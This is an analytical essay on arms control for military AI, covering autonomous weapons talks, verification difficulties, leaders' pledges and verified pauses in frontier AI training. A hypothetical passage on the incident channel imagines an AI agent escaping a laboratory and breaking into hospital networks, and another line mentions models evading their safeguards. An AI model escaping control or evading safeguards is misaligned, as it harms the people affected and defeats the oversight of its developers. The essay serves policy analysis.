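The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, such as a drone that keeps learning after its release and changes the criteria it uses to identify targets. It would also ban weapons designed or used to attack people directly, such as a small drone that searches for human shapes carrying rifles. A drone that searches for tanks would be allowed, even though there are people inside them, because its software is searching for an object.

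The limits on other autonomous weapons concern how armed forces use them. The ICRC has recommended limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting the area, duration and scale of an attack, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and ensuring that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time. A missile-defence gun on a warship at sea would easily meet these conditions, but a swarm sent to hunt for vehicles in a city for two days would not.

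Many governments support this two-part structure, but neither ban remained in the September text. At the preparatory meeting, the ICRC's delegate stressed that the group's old mandate was over and wanted states to settle such matters in treaty negotiations.

### The case against new rules

Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, because humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. This argument is stronger than campaigners sometimes allow. The law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These rules apply to any weapon, so they don't go out of date when the technology changes. It is already illegal for an army to use a weapon that it can't use within them, and banning a weapon that it can use lawfully would protect nobody from an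 unlawful attack.

One reply is that the law places duties on people, but with an autonomous weapon, nobody may have made the decision that went wrong. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that passed its tests, and it hits a bus after mistaking it for an army lorry. The commander didn't intend to hit the bus and may not have been reckless, so a court might find no one to convict. People also escape punishment for honest mistakes with ordinary weapons, but an autonomous weapon could make the same mistake in many places before anyone noticed.

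The US delegate said the group needed more time to discuss how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. Existing law may be sufficient in principle and still give a commander little guidance if governments haven't worked out what it requires. Austria worries that each country will interpret the law in its own way. A treaty could help by clarifying the law without changing it, and agreed guidelines could provide some of the same clarity.

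Opponents also argue that autonomy may save civilians, and Russia spoke of "big advantages" here. Software doesn't get tired or want revenge, and a drone can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. Human crews also make terrible mistakes. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and killed 42 people there.

Whether autonomy helps depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. Suppose human operators wrongly attack 2 per cent of the vehicles they examine, whatever the conditions. Software wrongly attacks 0.1 per cent in familiar conditions and 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones, such as a snowfall that hides the markings on ambulances. If conditions are unfamiliar 3 per cent of the time, the software's average is

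0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 30% ≈ 1%.

That is half the human rate. But on a snowy day, the software would wrongly attack about 300 out of 1,000 vehicles, and the operators about 20. These invented figures show why someone can believe that autonomy reduces error on average and still want to ban unpredictable weapons. They also show why the deletion of "predictable" from the September text mattered so much to Brazil.

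The argument from accuracy is harder to answer when the proposed ban covers all weapons that target people, because it would forbid even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Some supporters of the ban reply that it is wrong for a machine to choose which person dies, however accurate it is. A practical reply is that today's software may be poor at judging who is a lawful target. A tank can be recognised by its appearance, but whether a person is a lawful target often depends on behaviour, such as whether a wounded fighter is still fighting or trying to surrender. If software became good at judging this, only the moral objection would remain.

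The lack of an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon used to be a strong reason for delay. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Iran and Türkiye both complained about it when explaining their positions on an earlier resolution. China has in the past described the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it was launched. The agreement of September 2026 has weakened the objection about definitions, and the United States itself praised the new description as flexible and clear. India's version, that the technology is changing fast and rules should not stigmatise it, still has some force. States have yet to define how much human control is enough, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

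The last objection is that rivals won't comply, and the war in Ukraine shows why they might not. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish its attack alone keeps working when the link fails, so an army that gave up this ability would immediately lose more drones and hit fewer targets. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine already use such drones, and it is hard to imagine either of them stopping first.

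States would give up less military advantage under the treaty the ICRC wants than this suggests, because drones could still attack tanks and guns on their own. A state could also respond quickly to cheating. If State A updates its drones to hunt people, State B can do the same to its own within days, so A's advantage doesn't last once B finds out. But the same speed makes it easy for A to break the treaty, and B may not find out for a long time.

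### Working out who chose the target

In a hypothetical case, States A and B have both agreed to the ban on weapons that target people, and B sends an inspector to one of A's drone units.

An inspector would have trouble telling from a drone's hardware whether a pilot or a program chooses the target. Both kinds of drone need a camera, a computer, a motor and an explosive charge. Many remotely piloted drones have enough computing power on board to steer themselves, so a processor is weak evidence of autonomy. Nor does a radio link show that a person chooses the target, since the operator of an autonomous drone may want one just to watch.

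B could instead listen for signals during an attack. If a drone strikes while B is jamming every frequency, software may have been controlling it. But some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives the pilot a clear picture and sends out no radio signal. A pilot may also have picked the target before the link failed and left the software to follow it for the last few hundred metres. Such a strike would probably be legal under the ICRC's proposal, because a person chose the target.

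Next the inspector asks to see the software. A has good reason to refuse, because anyone who knows how the drone recognises a vehicle can work out how to disguise one. This is the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets that Coe and Vaynman described. Even with full access, the inspector may find a program that recognises both vehicles and people, because a drone needs to recognise people to avoid them. A single setting could determine whether it avoids or attacks them.

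Even if an inspector approves the drones' software, the inspected side can replace it on every drone that night. Sealing the computers might help in peacetime, but armies at war constantly change their software to get around new jamming, and neither side would agree to wait for an inspection each time.

Finally, even if a person does approve every attack, an inspector could not determine by examining the drone whether the operator studied each picture for a minute or just tapped a button whenever a box appeared on the screen.

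### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspecting the weapon achieves so little, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed keeping evidence of how people use it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they suggested that armed forces record each attack, including what the operator saw and did and who was accountable. The state would keep the records secret but could not alter them later without detection.

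The method depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing one frame of a video produces a completely different code. If the code has 256 binary digits, a forger would have to try about 10⁷⁷ files to find another with the same code, which no computer could do. The procedure has four steps.

1. The control station records the attack and calculates the hash.
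2. The state sends the hash, which reveals nothing about the contents, to an international body that notes the time it arrived.
3. If another state later complains about an attack, the body asks for the record of it.
4. Its experts calculate the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the state sent in the code.

This avoids two of the inspector's problems. A doesn't have to show anyone its software, and it doesn't matter how often it updates the drone, because the evidence concerns one attack at a time. The records could also expose operators who approve targets without thinking. If one person approved 100 attacks in ten minutes, they had an average of six seconds to consider each one. A state could also use the records to clear itself of a false accusation, which might calm a crisis.

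But the method has serious gaps. A matching code proves that a record is unchanged, but the record could have been false from the start. A state could film an operator pressing a button that does nothing while the software chooses the targets. It could also generate a false video before calculating the code. A short deadline for sending in codes would make this harder, but AI has made convincing video much quicker to produce than it was in 2013.

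A state might keep no record of its illegal attacks. The victim could report the time and place of a strike, and the international body could look for a matching code. But on a front with thousands of drone attacks a day, there would be codes for almost every minute, and the accused state could deny that the drone was its own. It could also refuse to hand over a record on grounds of military secrecy. That would look suspicious, but states at war often have real secrets to protect.

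The records also don't cover preparation, so the proposal can verify the use of weapons but not their possession. In peacetime there are no attacks to record, and a state could therefore stockpile drones that are ready to hunt people without breaking any rule this method can check.

Even a perfect record is useless without a standard to compare it with. If six seconds is not enough, a treaty has to specify how long is, or at least what the operator must know before approving an attack. But Russia insists that each state decide for itself what form human control takes. The September text also no longer includes traceability, which any system of records would depend on.

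### Blinding lasers, an unverified ban that lasted

The same convention contains a ban that has worked well without verification. In October 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It forbids states to use these lasers or transfer them to anyone else, but it does not forbid developing or storing them. It provides for no inspectors or declarations.

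Blinding laser weapons were close to reaching the battlefield at the time. A Chinese company was offering for sale a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one, which it cancelled that autumn. China, Russia and the United States all later joined the protocol. In the three decades since, no one has shown that an army at war used a weapon built to blind people permanently.

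Some incidents have come close to what the ban prohibits. In 2018 the Pentagon said that Chinese lasers had caused minor eye injuries to American aircrew in Djibouti, and in 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding sailors. China denied wrongdoing both times. The ban doesn't cover temporary dazzling, or accidental blinding by a laser with another purpose, such as measuring distance. These exceptions let states do most of what they want with lasers and still comply.

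That is probably one reason why the ban has lasted. Another is that blinding lasers were never very useful, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them with a rifle instead. Permanent blindness also horrified soldiers as well as campaigners, and any army's own troops could be blinded. Doctors can often recognise a laser burn on the retina, which provides some means of verification. States also acted before any army depended on the weapon.

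Autonomous weapons compare badly on most of these points. They are useful, armies have already used them, and they cause the same wounds as piloted drones. The proposed ban on targeting people comes closest to the laser ban, because it would leave armies with piloted drones for the same task and appeals to a similar revulsion. But piloted drones are a poor substitute under heavy jamming, unlike rifles, which replace blinding lasers very well.

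The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is better evidence against the claim that existing law is enough. The law already prohibited weapons that cause needless suffering, but governments disagreed about whether that rule covered blinding lasers, since blindness is arguably better than death. They therefore wrote a specific ban, which settled the question for armies and manufacturers without waiting for people to be blinded and a court to rule.

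### A treaty without the main producers

If the group fails in 2028, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might do so, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that needed consensus, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

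The ban on anti-personnel land mines began with a similar frustration. In 1996 CCW members tightened their protocol on mines but wouldn't prohibit them. Canada then invited every willing government to sign a complete ban in Ottawa, and 122 did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

The treaty still achieved a lot. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though mine clearance and the end of several wars also helped. The United States never joined but barely used anti-personnel mines for three decades. It had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so its restraint wasn't simply a response to the ban.

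The mine ban treaty did less well once its members felt threatened by a state outside it. Russia laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine after 2022, and in November 2024 the United States decided to supply some to Kyiv. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given up their mines when the danger from Russia seemed remote, but have since left the treaty because they concluded that going without mines was now too dangerous.

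The same countries would have an even stronger reason to stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons, because they may need these weapons to make up for having fewer soldiers than Russia. Singapore argued at the September meeting that a binding treaty could hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons. South Africa wants a binding treaty but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW.

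A treaty without the main producers would do little to limit the competition between them, but it could do more to limit the spread of the weapons. Members could refuse to make, buy or transfer drones that hunt people, and some manufacturers and banks might avoid a product that 100 countries had outlawed, as happened with land mines. These refusals would have less effect on drones than on mines, because anyone with the right software can turn a legal drone into an illegal one, and the cameras and processors it uses are ordinary commercial goods.

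Supporters who leave the CCW could also lose the chance of a weaker agreement that includes the main producers. About 100 states agreed in Dublin in 2008 to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China stayed out but continued to discuss a limited protocol in Geneva, and by 2011 they had a draft that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. Around 50 countries, most of them members of the new ban, rejected it because they feared it would make the newer weapons look legitimate. The talks collapsed, leaving the main producers with no specific limit on cluster munitions.

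## Leaders' pledges on military AI

On 29 October 2026 the United States voted against negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Three weeks later, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Leaders can make such a pledge quickly, and no other state can block it. They can also leave its main terms undefined, as the American and Chinese leaders have done in each of their statements on the subject since 2024.

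### Nuclear decisions in Lima

Biden and Xi made the first of these statements in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, so both governments have put the promise on record.

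When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, neither country gave up anything it was planning to do. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said nobody had feared that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control "a good place to start". The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. The agreement was a bigger step for China, which had suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

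The Lima pledge is also narrower than the 2022 commitment, which covered every action "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. An American president might have about ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If one program classified the warning as real and another recommended targets, the president would still make the decision, but with little basis for rejecting the software's output. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, had no authority to launch anything. His job was to inform the people who did, so a government could replace an officer like him with software and still keep the Lima pledge.

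Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the pledge, because the software that handles missile warnings is among the most secret that either has.

### The incident channel and Trump's "brakes"

Before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, lawmakers and AI executives urged Trump to use it to pursue a safety framework. On the day of the main talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. A few hours later, Xi called at the White House for AI to remain "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

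They did agree on two modest steps, a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' accounts of these steps match closely, differing mainly in what they call the technology. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, which the White House said the leaders had agreed to use. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. It also records that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

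The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and the Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the two sides have not yet agreed which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other. These gaps could be serious in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese hospital networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that this was not an attack. But the warning would also reveal that an American company had lost control of its model, and officials with no agreed duty to report might wait until they were sure of the facts.

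A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

Trump said the agreement would not slow American work on AI, telling reporters as the visit ended that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Four days later, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

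None of this contradicts the incident channel, since two states can warn each other of accidents while competing as hard as they like. It fits less well with the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would require some of the openness that Trump had ruled out. Sputnik also quotes Bessent as saying that the countries "are establishing" the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

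### Whether the November dialogue took place

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, before this series began. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

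The White House had promised only an exchange "by November", which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Washington may therefore consider the promise kept even if the officials never met. In its list, Beijing promised an exchange "in November", which the Shenzhen meeting would also satisfy.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, are both responsible for economic policy. This may help protect the talks from disputes between the two countries' armed forces. It also means that the people discussing AI do not command anyone who uses it in war, and that a trade dispute could halt the talks.

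### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their agreement on military AI in several ways in a CNBC interview, reported most fully in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without human involvement.

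All three promises would forbid software from starting a war, but they differ on what it may do once people have started one. For example, a drone might search a road and attack a lorry without human approval. Taken literally, the promise about any military decision would forbid the attack. The promise about major actions would probably allow it, since attacking one lorry is hardly a major action, and the promise about launching operations would certainly allow it.

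"Involved" is just as vague. A person might approve each target, watch the attack ready to stop it, or only launch the drones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. The United States has therefore promised to change its own rules if the leaders meant that someone must approve every attack, but neither army has to change anything if they meant only that someone must be involved at some stage.

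The Chinese account doesn't help to settle this. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI always under human control. This is close to what he had said in Washington and does not specifically mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. He may have given a fair account of the conversation, but China has not publicly committed itself to his version and so cannot be held to it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

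Bessent argued that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition", because the United States can stay ahead in AI and still keep people in charge of major operations. His argument holds for the decision to start a war, which nobody needs to make in a second, but it is less convincing for decisions during one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. If so, each pause for human judgement reduces the advantage the army is trying to gain. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

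American law could supply some of the missing detail. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Frudd reports that Congress has passed neither.

### Declarations open to other states

The United States has also sponsored a broader text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, first published in February 2023 and revised that November. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems rigorously throughout their use, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, using the broad wording of 2022, but the revised version left this out.

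A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul and in A Coruña, Spain. Each produced a document that governments could endorse, but none of the documents is legally binding or provides for compliance checks.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
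| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 a year later | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña document, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

China endorsed only the earliest and vaguest of the four. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and restored the broader wording on nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later. By 2026 the United States had dropped out too, and fewer than half of the roughly 85 countries at the summit signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while rivals moved ahead.

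The Political Declaration also shows that a pledge may have little effect on a government's own policy. In 2023 the United States promised rigorous testing, but in January 2026 Hegseth listed test and evaluation among possible blockers. He could do so without withdrawing from the declaration or explaining himself to the other 57 states that endorsed it. The White House called for more testing that June, but only after new models had evaded their safeguards.

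Britain now wants to try again with an agreement that would cover AI in general, not just weapons. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

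The independent checks would be the new element, since no leaders' statement on military AI has included any. They are also the part the largest powers are most likely to resist. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus and its declarations are political, like its 2015 endorsement of the norm against commercial hacking.

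### Rules of conduct at sea

The best historical argument for modest agreements between rivals comes from the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

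The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. They promised to keep their ships well clear of each other, to signal their intentions, not to simulate attacks by pointing weapons at passing ships, and not to shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. They also agreed to give three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping. The agreement did not limit how many warships either side could build or where it could send them, and it left out submerged submarines almost entirely.

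John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reached a similar view that year in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. Much of the public evidence is testimony like this, and relations between the two countries had improved in 1972 for other reasons, which may explain part of the fall. But Lehman was speaking after several years of renewed hostility, when incidents should have risen again if improved relations had been the only cause.

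The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. They avoided a serious collision, but Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States had sent the warships there to assert a right of passage that the Soviet Union denied.

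The United States and China have a worse record. Their defence ministries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. Here too the underlying dispute was whether the Americans should be there at all. American officials saw fewer such interceptions after Biden and Xi met in November 2023 and restored military talks, so the leaders' meeting seems to have achieved something the written rules had not.

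The Shenzhen pledge compares poorly with the 1972 agreement mainly because compliance is harder to observe. The 1972 agreement was also legally binding, but that explains little of the difference. Its rules covered things a captain could see. "Well clear" is vague, but experienced sailors know roughly what it means, and the navies met every year to review incidents, often with photographs. Those meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even an inspector who has the drone in hand cannot see whether a human approved its target.

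In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It could cover how an uncrewed ship should behave near another country's vessels, or how it should signal that nobody is on board. An incident in December 2016 shows some need for such rules. A Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the drone's support ship watched, and kept it for five days. The rules would not restrict most of the competition, including the choice of targets in war, but each side could see whether the other was following them. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces would be a natural place for them.

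### A step towards treaties, or a substitute

A promise is easy to make, so a rival can learn little from it. Even in the Stag Hunt, where both states do best if neither arms, a state that plans to arm is better off if its rival holds back, so it would promise restraint whatever it intended. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. By this reasoning, Xi should learn almost nothing about American intentions from hearing Trump say that humans should stay in charge, and vice versa.

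Promises are more informative when a government turns them into orders that its own people must follow. A month after the Lima summit, Congress used the annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Officers and legislators can cite a statute against a later administration more easily than they can cite a summit statement. China has published no comparable law.

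Supporters argue that pledges also build habits that help states carry out a later treaty. In Stockholm in September 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made a political commitment to announce large military exercises in Europe and to accept inspections they could not refuse. Fifteen months later, the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required far more intrusive inspections. Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains both decisions better than the first explains the second. Still, by the time of the treaty, Soviet officers had already received foreign inspectors without serious incident.

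The opposite worry is that a pledge reduces the pressure for anything stronger. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Without a treaty or inspections, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service within a few years, faster than under any previous treaty. But no treaty limiting these weapons followed. Three decades later, the United States complained that Russia had not kept its promises, but had no agreed way to prove it.

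Leaders' vague pledges on military AI have not yet displaced a treaty that the great powers wanted, and for now the alternative is probably no pledge at all. The danger that they will displace one will be greater in 2028, when the Geneva group has to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. A government that opposes a protocol could then cite the leaders' agreement as proof that the issue is already being dealt with.

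Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, according to AsiaOne. They could put the Shenzhen agreement in writing there, and first settle whether it applies to "any" military decision or only to "major" ones.

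## Proposals for a verified pause in frontier AI

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. Some people would therefore limit the training of frontier AI (the most capable current general models), which happens earlier and is easier to see. A single frontier model can search for software flaws, sort intelligence and help plan a campaign. A limit on training applies once, before the model can be copied, whereas a rule about military use has to be enforced at every headquarters that runs a copy.

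A frontier training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and enough electricity for a city. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that monitoring this computing power, or compute, is one of the most promising ways to check what developers are doing, partly because more capable systems will probably need more of it.

A pause in training would stop armies from getting better models, but they could still keep the ones they have and build weapons around them.

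### The checks in Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published in July 2026. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They pause frontier development in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the group's scenario. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

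Each country would first declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says states could start doing this immediately. These inspections would catch a false count or a missing rack of chips, but they would miss chips in an undeclared building.

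Chips could also report their own location. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes a hundredth of a second, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would expose a chip smuggled to another continent. It would not find older chips without the feature, or chips their owners had disconnected.

Hidden chips are the biggest worry. Plan A would track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited "whitesites", according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million such chips, 300,000 would be untracked, three times as many as xAI's Memphis data centre had when it opened in 2024. Whether that would be enough for a breakout depends on how much compute the paused models had needed. A secret site that size would also need a large supply of electricity and would give off a great deal of heat.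 *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Anyone cheating on a pause would have trouble replacing the tracked chips with ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one H100, a leading AI chip, at $40,000. Hundreds of cheap chips are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and lose time passing data to one another.

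Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Plan A would therefore allow training only in audited clusters, where operators keep records of the work. Auditors could repeat a random sample of that work on their own machines and compare the results. These audits would detect large secret training runs more reliably than small ones. If 5 per cent of the recorded hours hid secret training, a sample of 100 hours would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent did, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

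A pause in frontier AI would leave a serious gap for arms control. A program that recognises lorries from the air is tiny compared with a frontier model, and an army could train one on a few machines. Adapting an existing general model to military work also takes far less compute than training it from scratch. A pause could therefore slow the development of much better AI systems for planning and hacking while leaving most of the weapons discussed in the Geneva talks unaffected.

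A limit on compute would not stop gains in efficiency either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that such a limit would not really pause AI, because models would keep improving through better data and methods. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given model every eight months, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much compute. Chinese companies have had to concentrate on such gains because American export controls restrict their supply of chips. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks on one platform at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

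Plan A proposes making research public so that both governments know which methods improve efficiency and can adjust the limit. But a secret project could read the same research and use the methods from it.

None of this is ready to use. Plan A allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to assemble enough untrackable compute.

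### Why time favours a cheat

A pause that both sides keep may still become harder to protect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which he calls diffusion. If G is the gap in capability, the follower's progress each month is

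own research + 0.106 × G.

In a simplified model with steady speeds, a follower would need about 30 months to catch up with a halted leader without copying from it. Diffusion makes the follower nearly five times as fast at first, which would close the gap in about six months if that speed lasted. But the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months.

If both countries pause, their capabilities stay the same, but they keep installing chips to serve customers and study safety. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Secret research begun a year into the pause would therefore start out twice as fast as research begun on the first day. A follower that cheated from the start would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. If it waited two years before cheating, it would need only 5.74 months,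 even though the visible gap had not changed. The leader's time to respond would shrink by the same amount.

Gan puts a value on each outcome to decide whether either country would cheat. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's total by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

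| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring to deter cheating. If one country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it restarts its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. If p is the chance of discovery within the window, honesty pays when

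2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 32 per cent.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan assumes that a system that would uncover cheating m times a month on average costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or once every 18 months. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches 32 per cent only if the window lasts at least 6.89 months, a length Gan calls the critical window.

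| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Value of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

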